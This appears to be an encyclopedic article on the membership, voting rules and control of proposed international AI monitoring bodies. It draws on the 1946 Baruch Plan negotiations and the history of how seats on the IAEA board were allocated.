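# Membership and control of international AI monitoring institutions

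## What an AI monitoring body does and who can control it

An AI monitoring body is an international institution that gathers evidence on the development of artificial intelligence, for example by reviewing published research or sending inspectors into a company's data centre. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. Some proposals would also let the body require a state or a company to delay, restrict or stop a model or the training run that produces it.

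States created inspectorates for nuclear energy and chemical weapons in the twentieth century, but they have created none for AI. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and for a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Membership and control are a large part of the difficulty of creating such a body. A state has reason to stay out if it expects others to outvote it or its rivals to read its companies' secrets, and the body would have little to monitor without the states where the leading companies operate.

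### The tasks, from assessment to intervention

An AI monitoring body's possible tasks, from least to most intrusive for companies and states, are scientific assessment, shared testing, incident reporting, setting standards, inspection and intervention. This order reflects how much outsiders get to see and decide. It is rough, since a strict standard can burden a company more than a brief inspection.

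Scientific assessment requires less of others than a monitoring body's other functions. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) call collecting information the least intrusive task that states can give a central body. For AI, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. Its experts would assess topics such as how regulation affects innovation and what advanced systems with both civilian and harmful uses can do. The United Nations now has a body of this type, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), the panel and an accompanying Global Dialogue on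 AI Governance originated in a General Assembly resolution of August 2025.

Shared testing requires a company to let outsiders work with its models. The testers are usually AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced models and can pool their methods and results. Incident reporting goes further, because the company or its government must disclose what went wrong. The signatories of a non-binding, French-led declaration of November 2026 back independent evaluations that cover malicious use and loss of control, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and "early warning systems" for serious incidents, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

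Standards prescribe conduct, whereas the earlier tasks only record it. Standards can work without penalties. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards for air travel, and a state that departs from one must notify the organization. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the jurist Jianyun Huang attributes the near-universal adoption of these standards to that modest duty, because it lets every state see who deviates. He concedes that such expert bodies can recommend but cannot compel.

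Inspection is the first task on the ladder that allows real verification, which means checking through measurement, records or visits that a state or company does what it has agreed to do. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) dates the idea of an "IAEA for AI" to mid-2023 and reports three main criticisms: that states do not agree on the risk from frontier AI, that AI is intangible software, and that the IAEA failed. The paper responds to the second criticism that the trained model may be intangible, but developing it requires hugely expensive equipment and energy. This is a good answer as long as frontier training needs large data centres, but it helps less with a finished model, which anyone with a copy can run elsewhere. Inspectors also cannot learn what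 a model can do by counting chips.

Intervention is the strongest power a monitoring body could have, and even the IAEA lacks it. The IAEA's board can refer a state to the UN Security Council for breaking its commitments, but the agency cannot itself act against that state. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body considered an international AI agency but chose not to recommend one at that time. It listed monitoring, verification and enforcement among the "harder functions" that AI might one day require.

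Helping states get access to AI does not fit on this ladder, because it offers them a benefit instead of making demands on them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it as one of four institutional models for AI, with precedents in the international vaccine alliance Gavi and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank. It still matters for monitoring, since a state may accept inspectors in return for computing power, models or expertise.

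In late 2026 the existing bodies only assess the science, test some models, exchange some information on incidents and draft standards. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a division of labour in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write technical requirements, national governments make and enforce the law, and independent evaluators check compliance. According to the article, it is unsettled who holds the power to enforce the rules and which countries have a say in them.

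### Where control lies

A state can steer an international body in at least eight ways. Several examples below come from *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a survey by the research group Forethought. Forethought calls it a rough note and says that much of it came from conversations with language models. The survey is convenient for looking up voting rules, but it is weak evidence of why states chose them.

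- The entry test is the condition for joining. NATO, the Western military alliance, admits a new member only once it meets certain domestic political requirements and has brought its forces up to agreed levels.
- Seats on the governing board decide who acts between meetings of all the members. On the IAEA's board of 35, Forethought counts 13 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology and 22 that the general conference fills by election.
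- The voting rule may give one member a veto. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to states in economic distress, weights votes largely by the size of each economy and needs 85 per cent of them to amend its rules. The United States alone has enough to block.
- The choice of the secretariat's head settles who runs the permanent staff. The World Health Organization appoints its director-general by a two-thirds vote. ITER, an international fusion project with seven members, needs unanimity, so any of the seven can refuse a candidate.
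- The budget gives power to whoever sets the contributions. Under a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the members of the executive council, at first only the United States and China, would pay for the body on a scale that they set themselves.
- Access to confidential data decides who learns what the body learns. The French-led declaration foresees a public repository for non-sensitive results, so the sensitive ones need a rule of their own.
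- The right to start an inspection may belong to the staff, the board or any member. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention any member state may request an inspection of another.
- The terms of ratification determine whose approval brings the treaty into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires 44 named states to ratify, and for want of some of them it has never taken effect. For the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed and will host, ratification has only begun: China was the first of 38 founding members to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

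Many bodies lack some governing arrangements at first. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) scored AI institutions on whether they had a charter, secretariat, budget, decision rules and defined membership, and the Chinese-led WAICO came last.

The written rules also don't show all of a member's influence. The IMF's executive board seldom votes and looks for consensus, but its members negotiate knowing how a vote would go. Political scientists can calculate this influence, for instance with the Shapley value, which measures what a member adds to each coalition it might join. The two points about information probably matter more for an AI monitoring body than for a lending institution, because an inspector may learn how a company trains its best model, which the company's competitors and their governments would like to know.

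### Broad membership or demanding rules

Koremenos and colleagues compare international institutions on five dimensions. Membership is who may belong, including whether non-state bodies may. Scope is the range of issues covered. Centralization is how much of the work a single body performs, from collecting data to enforcing rules. Control is how members reach decisions, which the researchers observe mainly through voting rules. Flexibility is how much an institution can adapt to new circumstances, either through escape clauses, which let a state depart from a rule temporarily, or by renegotiating the whole agreement.

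Centralization and control can vary independently. A body may collect information for everyone with hardly any effect on who governs it. This helps explain why states agree to scientific panels much sooner than to inspectorates.

The article uses these dimensions to develop sixteen conjectures about the designs that states choose. It does not formally derive them, and it assumes that states design institutions deliberately to serve their own interests. Several are relevant to AI. Where members have strong incentives to cheat, membership tends to be small, partly because the other members must suspend their own cooperation to punish each violation. Where states doubt one another's intentions, they set a demanding entry test, because a state that intends to cheat will not want to meet its demands. Disputes over who gains favour a larger membership, since more members offer more ways to balance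 one state's loss against another's gain. Uncertainty about the consequences of an agreement leads states to insist on a veto. But as membership grows, each member has to accept less individual control, as European Union members did when enlargement brought more majority voting.

A larger membership also makes an institution less flexible. Koremenos and colleagues observe that commodity agreements among forty or so countries come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the G7, the group of seven rich democracies. This is a serious drawback for a body that monitors AI, because AI capabilities change within months.

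Frontier AI combines the problems of cheating, dividing gains and uncertainty. A developer that secretly trained a model beyond an agreed limit might gain a lasting lead, which argues for a small body with strict entry requirements. But nearly every country has an interest in access to the technology, which argues for a broad one. Membership rules alone cannot meet both needs. Nobody can say with confidence what the next generation of models will do, so the strongest states will also want vetoes. The article suggests using membership to deal with cheating and a wider scope to deal with the division of gains. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar bargain, offering peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons.

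A large body can still decide quickly if it votes by simple majority, but powerful states tend to accept this only if the body has little power over them. According to Forethought, they made sure that resolutions of the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote, would not bind them. Western powers likewise accepted equal votes in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, because it was mostly a forum for negotiation and was easy to leave. Requiring unanimity reassures members but slows decisions. Weighted votes attract powerful states, but weaker members may comply less. It is therefore hard for a body to include many states, decide quickly and bind its members, and an AI body that starts with all states and equal votes will probably have little power over any of them.

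The evidence for this is suggestive. Forethought cites a dataset of about 300 organisations in which security bodies were more likely than others to require unanimity, and governments may well treat an AI inspectorate as a security body. In a survey it also cites, about a thousand delegates to some fifty organisations rated problem-solving lower where decisions needed consensus and higher where the secretariat was autonomous. These ratings are delegates' opinions of their own organisations, and nobody has measured the organisations' actual results.

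### Companies in a system of states

Treaties bind states, but companies own the models and the data about them, and employ most of the people who understand them. The United Nations report calls this a mismatch between the dominant role of the private sector and the system of international politics. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023) argues that the UN should build norms and consensus and leave technical regulation aside, because the companies are mostly American and the UN has limited technical capacity for oversight.

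An inspectorate for AI would in any case need the companies' cooperation, and they could take part in several capacities.

A company can be a voting member or elect one. Gavi's board has one seat for the vaccine industry, five for developing countries, five for donor countries, and one each for civil society and research institutes. Companies can also have a lesser role as advisers. The forum that advises on the European Union's AI Act elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one for commercial and one for non-commercial views (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Companies can also sign a text alongside governments. Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed the French-led declaration, though the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions.

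A company under inspection has duties but no vote. Its own government usually imposes those duties by joining the treaty and passing a law. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1998, for example, national courts enforce the rules, and a central inspection system checks that each state polices its own firms. An obvious weakness of this approach for AI is that it depends heavily on the few governments that have frontier developers to police.

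The last role, supplying evaluators, is easy to overlook. Few people can test a frontier model, and many of them work for the companies that build one. A monitoring body could borrow evaluators from these companies, hire them away or train its own. If it borrows them, the companies gain influence over its findings even if they have no seats on the body.

### Capture and blockage

One worry in the debate on AI monitoring is that the leading states and companies will capture the monitoring body and use it to protect their position. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) identifies capture by industry as a risk that any AI institution must allow for. States can also entrench themselves for a long time. Japan and Germany still have no permanent seat on the UN Security Council because the victors of the Second World War shared out those seats in 1944 and 1945. Similarly, a board that reserved seats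 for the AI leaders of 2026 could preserve their rank long after they had lost the lead.

The other worry is that states with little at stake in frontier development will block the body or slow it down. Huang judges that diverse membership has often produced deadlock at the IAEA, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, goes especially far to protect minorities. Its council has four chambers, with room for landlocked states, and a substantive decision generally needs two-thirds of all members and the approval of each chamber. The United States had wanted weighted votes and, according to Forethought, stayed out when it did not get them.

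Protecting an institution against domination by one state tends to make deadlock more likely, and vice versa, because each new veto gives another member a way to stop the work. Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, found a compromise in its early years. The United States held more than half of the votes. When members could not agree unanimously on a major decision, it needed partners with a further 12.5 per cent, which meant some European support. For launches, contracts and a few other matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after sixty days. The United States could reach that without the Europeans, so they could delay these decisions but not block them.

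## The Baruch Plan of 1946: no agreement on the veto

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority that would control nuclear energy, with no veto to protect states that broke the rules. The Soviet Union would not accept the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, because influential people in the country that held the monopoly seriously considered giving it up. They warn that it is a single case, and note that states, not companies, controlled and funded nuclear technology in its early decades.

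The negotiations took place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created on 24 January 1946. Its twelve members were the eleven states then on the Security Council, plus Canada. The Commission decided by majority, but it could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each had a veto.

### What Baruch changed

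The American proposal began as a State Department study. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the study committee, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, head of a large public power agency, did most of the work. The board included a senior business leader and a member from the chemical company Monsanto (Atomic Archive, 1946). The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had the most influence on the result, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

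The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium and to run every activity with a military use. States could still operate civilian power plants under the authority's licence and with its fuel. The monopoly on activities with a military use would make violations easier to recognise, because any plant doing this work outside the authority would be illegal, and inspectors would not have to find out whether its operator was diverting material.

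The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) later supported part of this reasoning. Inspectors can check a plant by weighing and analysing what goes in and what comes out, and looking for missing material. The Commission found this adequate for mines and refineries if inspectors had unrestricted access, but not for plants that separate uranium isotopes, or for reactors and the chemical works that extract plutonium from their fuel. An international agency would have to appoint the managers of the separation and extraction plants, and of some reactors. The Commission also considered it almost impossible to detect the secret manufacture of a bomb itself, so the agency would have to prevent anyone from accumulating the fuel for one.

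President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch presented his version on 14 June 1946. He kept the authority but, as Zaidi and Dafoe read the plan, left the mining and refining of nuclear materials to private industry, under inspection or licence. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for as little interference as possible with existing private and corporate arrangements.

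The Acheson–Lilienthal report was deliberately silent on enforcement and the veto, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Baruch's larger change was to have the treaty fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or obstructing its work. Under the UN Charter, however, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five great powers agreed, so each of them could veto its own punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch told the Commission. He argued that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

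### Who gives up what first

Baruch set out a clear order of steps but no dates. States would first adopt a charter for the authority. One of the authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, and it would take control of dangerous activities in stages. The United States would release some information during the talks, more after ratification, and still more once the authority existed. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the whole system was working, with penalties in place.

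Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order, putting the ban before inspection (Gromyko, 1946, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*). The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that the parties would destroy all their atomic weapons within three months. The proposal set no such deadline for inspection, and a committee would consider how to police production and what sanctions to apply. Zaidi and Dafoe add that each state would punish violations under its own law, and that the Security Council would keep its veto over all atomic matters.

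Under the sequence the United States proposed, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its mines and the state of its research while the United States still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, which were what the United States did not know about Soviet science and about Soviet uranium. The Soviet Union would have had to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have left partway through without losing much. It could also have built more bombs after leaving, whereas the Soviet Union could not have made its mines secret again.

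The Soviet sequence shifted the danger to the United States, which would have destroyed its arsenal before any inspector could establish whether others were building one. The danger was real, because Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build the bomb, as the historian David Holloway writes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. American officials also counted on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, because the United States had reduced its other forces after the war.

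The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed a partial remedy in which the authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. Baruch kept this idea, but it would have helped only after the plants existed, and the dispute was about the months or years before that. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any order of steps could have worked. They argue that monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked like a threat to the Soviet state's existence.

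### A majority for the United States

Baruch did not specify who would sit on the authority's board or how it would vote. In December the Commission still listed the authority's organisation, financing and staffing among the questions it had yet to study. The Soviet government therefore had to judge how it would fare in the authority from its experience of the UN, above all of the Commission.

The Commission's members were the United States, the Soviet Union, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Egypt, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland and the United Kingdom. China's Nationalist government was then an American ally. When the debate opened on 19 June, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico spoke in favour of Baruch's plan. In the final vote, only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Seven votes made a majority, so the United States could have lost three of the nine states that voted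 with it and still won.

Gromyko rejected the American plan at a closed meeting on 24 July. *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (Nuremberg.media, 2021), a Russian account, stresses that a majority would have made the decisions, outside the Security Council's control, and that the United States clearly had that majority. The Commission's final recommendations gave Moscow a further reason for concern, because they would have let the Commission itself decide, by its usual majority, when one stage of the transition was complete and the next could begin. In practice, the United States and its friends could have decided when American disarmament was due.

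### The vote of December 1946

The two sides were closer on technical matters. On 26 September the Commission's scientists, including the Soviet member, unanimously adopted a report that found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible. The Soviet member added that most of the conclusions were hypothetical because the information was limited. The report left open whether control was politically feasible.

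Soviet policy on inspection also changed that autumn. According to Holloway, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned on 12 October that his government appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed to Stalin that they call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system. Stalin approved two days later. Both governments now publicly supported inspection, but they still disagreed about the veto and the order of steps.

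A General Assembly resolution of 14 December concealed the first of these disagreements. It placed the future system "within the framework of the Security Council", which suited the Soviet Union, but said that the inspecting bodies would get their powers from a separate treaty, which suited the United States. This wording allowed the resolution to pass unanimously.

Baruch pressed the Commission to adopt his principles before the end of the year, when some of its members would change. The Commission approved them on 20 December. The Soviet delegate then took no part in drafting the report, and Poland objected that no report would help until the great powers agreed on principle. The drafting committee could not agree on the clauses against the veto and sent them to the full Commission marked as disputed. The final text kept the clauses, which barred any veto over punishment and any veto that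 would obstruct the agency's inspections.

The Commission adopted the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A US government chronology hosted by ICAAD dates the vote to 30 December, while the Department of Energy's *International Control* dates it to 31 December. The abstentions did not prevent adoption in the Commission, but the plan also needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union could veto it there. In March 1947 the Council asked for a second report.

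According to the Department of Energy, the plan had effectively failed by early 1947, though token debate continued into 1948. In November 1951 the United States, Britain and France still wanted to keep the UN majority's plan as the basis for control unless someone devised a better one, according to the chronology from ICAAD. Moscow again replied with a proposal to ban the weapons, more than five years after Gromyko's first draft.

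### Did either government want an agreement?

The Department of Energy's history attributes the Soviet abstention to the plan's terms. Moscow was unwilling to give up its veto, and its stated objection was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. On this reading, a different plan might have had a chance.

Holloway is more doubtful. He does not take Stalin and Molotov's careful editing of their proposals as a sign that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They needed a coherent alternative to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. That recollection is late and comes to us through a book published in 2009, so it is weak evidence on its own. The crash programme of 1945 is better evidence, although a government may build a weapon and still be willing to trade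 it away.

Historians also disagree about American motives. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock, who holds that Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy. Gregg Herken, the historian they rely on most, gives more weight to vanity, pointing to Baruch's refusal to be a mere "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report. But Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the people who wrote that report believed in it. They judge that several causes were each enough to make the plan fail. By the middle of 1946, they write, the US administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

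Some of Baruch's contemporaries thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if control broke down, so would cooperation in the UN, and a veto would make little difference. Wallace added that the other signatories would be free to act against a violator anyway, even by going to war. These arguments are persuasive about punishment but less so about inspection, because a state that can veto an inspection can keep the others from discovering a violation.

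If removing the veto over punishment was worth so little, Baruch could have traded that demand for something more useful. He did not, perhaps because he had told the American public how much it mattered and could no longer back down. But the Soviet Union would still have had to reveal its secrets first even if he had dropped the demand, so the quarrel over the veto was probably not enough to defeat the plan. The order of steps was a harder problem. The evidence that neither government expected a settlement is also fairly strong, though it is weaker for Moscow than for Washington because historians have had far less Soviet material.

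### Consequences for safety and civilian access

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, followed by Britain in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952 and the Soviet Union in November 1955. Zaidi and Dafoe put the number of warheads at fewer than 20 in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

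The Soviet bomb programme was already under way when Baruch spoke, so the failure of the talks did not cause it. It is harder to say how far the failure contributed to the later growth of the arsenals. A working authority would have forbidden that growth, but the arms race also arose from the wider conflict between the two powers. The failure more clearly explains why there was no international nuclear inspectorate until the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957.

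The authority Baruch proposed would have leased nuclear fuel to states and licensed research reactors, the production of radioactive tracers and some power generation. Without it, civilian users depended for access on national governments and their agreements with one another. Not all the restrictions of those years resulted from the failed talks, since the United States had passed its own Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, four months before the vote.

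The promised access also depended on both American plans' mistaken assumption that the authority could "denature" fuel, or make it useless for weapons, before handing it out. Baruch cautioned that the public overestimated this safeguard, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing is not technically possible. Even a successful authority would have had to supply less fuel than its designers hoped or watch the recipients more closely.

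## The International Atomic Energy Agency: who sits on the board

The International Atomic Energy Agency began work eleven years after Baruch's speech, with much smaller aims. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects facilities, but it does not own the world's uranium or run its dangerous plants. Its members have argued about seats on the governing board since they were writing the statute. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) reconstructs these negotiations mainly from the agency's records, which are better evidence of what delegates said in meetings than of what they settled in private.

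### Twelve states write a statute

President Eisenhower proposed the agency to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. The United States then held quiet talks with the Soviet Union while drafting a statute with seven other states. It gave the draft to the Soviet Union in July 1955, and in August it sent copies to the 84 states that belonged to the UN or its specialised agencies, 40 of which commented. The two governments agreed to convene a working group of twelve states, which met in Washington from February 1956. Its members were the United States, the Soviet Union, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Portugal and South Africa.

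The American draft proposed a board of sixteen members. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of nuclear material and technical assistance, and five to other principal producers and contributors of material. The General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, would elect the other six. Israel complained that no major international organisation chose its governing body in such a convoluted way.

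India feared that a few industrial countries would dominate the board and create a "colonial situation" in the atomic age. It suggested dividing the world into eight regions, and the group adopted almost the same list. The Soviet Union unsuccessfully proposed assigning particular states to regions. It and Czechoslovakia also wanted to invite the People's Republic of China to the conference that would approve the statute. Belgium, then a leading source of uranium, argued that producers had a right to seats because the agency could not exist without their material. Burma thought this risked creating a monopoly, and Egypt wanted any state that claimed nuclear superiority to prove it.

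The group settled on a board of 23. Eighty-six states attended the conference in New York that autumn. The drafters defended their text as a "delicate balance", and the conference left the rules for the board unchanged. The Philippines proposed abolishing the producers' seats but did not press for a vote. An amendment to guarantee Africa and the Middle East two elected seats failed. Seventy states signed the statute, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957, when the eighteenth state ratified it.

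Eleven of the twelve states that drafted the IAEA's statute took seats on its first board without having to win an election. The statute named the twelfth, Belgium, as one of four producers that would take turns on the board. States that saw the text only at the conference could change very little. A government that wants influence over an AI monitoring body would be wise to join the drafting group.

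### How Article VI fills the seats

Under Article VI of the statute, the outgoing board designates some of its successors each year and the General Conference elects the rest.

A preparatory commission designated thirteen members of the first board. It first chose Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States as the five states most advanced in nuclear technology. These five covered North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe, so the commission then chose the most advanced state in each of the other five regions, namely Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia and Japan. It also designated two producers of uranium or similar material and one supplier of technical assistance. The General Conference elected ten more members.

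A reform that took effect in 1973 abolished the seats for producers and suppliers, made Africa a separate region, and combined the Middle East with South Asia. The board now has 35 members, 13 designated and 22 elected. Of the elected seats, five go to Latin America, four to Africa, four to Western Europe, three to Eastern Europe, two to the Middle East and South Asia, one to Southeast Asia and the Pacific, and one to the Far East. The other two move between regions. Elected members serve for two years and cannot stand again immediately. Designated members serve for one year, but the board can designate them again each year. As early as 1969, the United States described the designated seats as "de facto permanent".

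The IAEA statute gives each member of the board one vote and requires a two-thirds majority for the budget. Every state also has one vote in the General Conference, where IAEA rules require two-thirds of those present to approve an amendment. No state has a veto on the board, although the 1946 talks had stalled over the veto. A case that the board refers to the Security Council can still be vetoed there. States can also block decisions as a group. In 1985 Belgium said that no plan to enlarge the board had a chance unless it preserved the "blocking third".

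The board has grown more slowly than the agency's membership. The membership figures up to 1973 come from an Egyptian delegate whom Mayhew cites. The 2025 figure is calculated from the number of states that made up two-thirds of the members that year.

| Year | Designated | Elected | Whole board | Members of the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 60 |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 75 |
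| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 103 |
| 2025 | 13 | 22 | 35 | about 180 |

In 1957 nearly two members in five had a seat. Now about one in five does.

### Who got seats, and how fast

The first dispute over board seats concerned an unwritten agreement. Three of the ten elected seats in 1957 belonged to no particular region. According to a South African delegate, the twelve drafters had agreed among themselves that one would go to Africa and the Middle East and two to Latin America, though not every government felt bound by the agreement. Morocco stood for one of the three seats and lost; Guatemala, Peru and Turkey were elected. In 1961 the General Conference approved two more elected seats and an amendment writing the shares of Latin America and of Africa and the Middle East into the statute, yet at the same session it again elected no African candidate. India called this "somewhat amazing, to put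 it mildly". As a stopgap, the board let Ghana and Tunisia attend without a vote. The amendment took effect only in February 1963.

A state did not need its region's consent to hold a designated seat. South Africa held one in 1957, 1963 and 1973 as the most advanced state in its region. Morocco's ambassador recalled in 1996 that the African group had excluded South Africa throughout apartheid. Assigning seats by technical rank can therefore give a region a representative that its other states reject.

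The Soviet Union complained in 1961 that the Western powers and their allies had an "automatic voting majority". It wanted board seats split equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. In 1970 the General Conference adopted a Western-backed enlargement of the board over Soviet objections, by 54 votes to nine with 13 abstentions. The Soviet Union stayed in the agency, although in 1946 it had refused to accept an authority with a Western majority. It probably stayed because the IAEA had no claim on Soviet bombs or uranium mines, so losing a vote mattered far less.

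China gained a seat much more easily. When the People's Republic joined in 1984, the board recommended an extra designated seat for it "unanimously and even without any discussion". China took the seat that year, six years before the amendment came into force. By then developing countries had been asking for more elected seats for seven years. A board designed on the same lines could probably add a seat for a new leader in AI, but it would be less likely to add seats for states with little to offer or withhold.

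### The enlargement of 1999

In 1977, Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for five more elected seats on the board. Africa then had 25 of the agency's 109 members, or 23 per cent, but only 15 per cent of the board's seats. The United States answered that technical advancement and financial support should count alongside geography. Niger replied that the regions asking for seats included the main uranium producers.

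In 1988 a working group compared six measures for allocating board seats: number of member states, population, nuclear power, research capability, production of source material and contributions to the budget. It concluded that no single measure was sufficient. An AI board would have the same difficulty, because "most advanced in AI" could refer to computing power, models, researchers or chip manufacturing, and each measure would favour different states. IAEA members also disagreed about the size of the board. The United States warned that a board of 44 would cost more and struggle to reach consensus, while several European governments expected a larger board to be more transparent and to satisfy regions with few seats.

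On 1 October 1999, the General Conference finally approved an amendment that would enlarge the board to 43 members, 18 designated and 25 elected. Before the enlargement takes effect, two-thirds of the agency's members must accept the amendment. The board must also adopt a list that places every member state in a region, and the General Conference must confirm it, each by a vote of 90 per cent of those present and voting.

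By 2025 only 68 states had accepted the amendment, which needed 120. The number required rises as the agency gains members, and was 96 in 2007. Eight states accepted between 2017 and 2025. At that pace the remaining 52 acceptances would take about half a century, even if no new members joined. In a leaflet from the IAEA's legal office, the director general, Rafael Grossi, appeals to governments to accept the amendment "as soon as possible".

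Agreeing on the list of regions may be harder still. In 1998 the Arab states objected to placing Israel in the Middle East and South Asia before a peace settlement, and the 90 per cent rule gave them much of the protection they wanted. Regional groups do not have to admit any state, and a state outside every group cannot win an elected seat. Kazakhstan tried for three decades to join a group. In 2025 it announced it would stand against the Philippines for the Far East's seat, and after hurried negotiations the Far East group admitted it. Twelve members still have no region, and most of them have not accepted the amendment that would give them one.

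Mayhew finds that developing countries have generally pushed for a larger board and developed countries have resisted or delayed. Delay benefits the states that already have seats, because the old board continues in the meantime. In 1982 Spain proposed a way around this, a formula that would expand the board as the agency grew and give designated seats to the states with the most nuclear generating capacity. Developing countries largely ignored it, and the Soviet Union later called a version of it radical. Such a formula may suit AI better than nuclear power, because the leading states in AI could change before an amendment came into force.

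### Inspection in return for access

The statute requires the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve any military purpose. The benefits include electricity, cancer treatment, food safety and water management. Inspections, which the agency calls safeguards, at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, greatly enlarged the inspectors' work by obliging every member state without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive safeguards. In exchange, many of these states insisted on a clause that protects their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty also places restrictions on nuclear exports to states that the agency does not inspect, so a state that refuses inspectors risks losing access to nuclear technology.

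The treaty does not require states with nuclear weapons to accept the same inspections as states without them, which is an obvious ground for complaint. At a UN conference in 1968, the latter asked the agency to reconsider the makeup of its board in light of its new duties and to give developing countries more seats. The agency then enlarged the board in 1973, which gave states without nuclear weapons more say over inspections but did not make the inspections equal.

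Access has been unequal too. In Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, a former agency staff member writes that many developing countries still depend on a small group of mostly richer states for advanced nuclear science. Still, 178 of the UN's 193 member states belonged to the agency in 2024. This shows that states prefer membership to staying out, but not that they find the terms fair, since states that refuse inspection can lose nuclear imports.

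### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) contains the best-developed plan for an "IAEA for AI" among those discussed here. Politicians, academics and the heads of OpenAI had already raised the idea. Belfield's plan has four parts.

- National regulators would watch training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. They might eventually have to approve a run in advance, inspect the data centre and authorise the model's release.
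- An International AI Agency would harmonise national rules, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI.
- A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would stop exports of the most advanced AI chips to states that did not comply with the agency's rules.
- The United States, its allies and leading Western companies would train frontier models together. The model for this is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners that pay more get earlier access and more of the technology.

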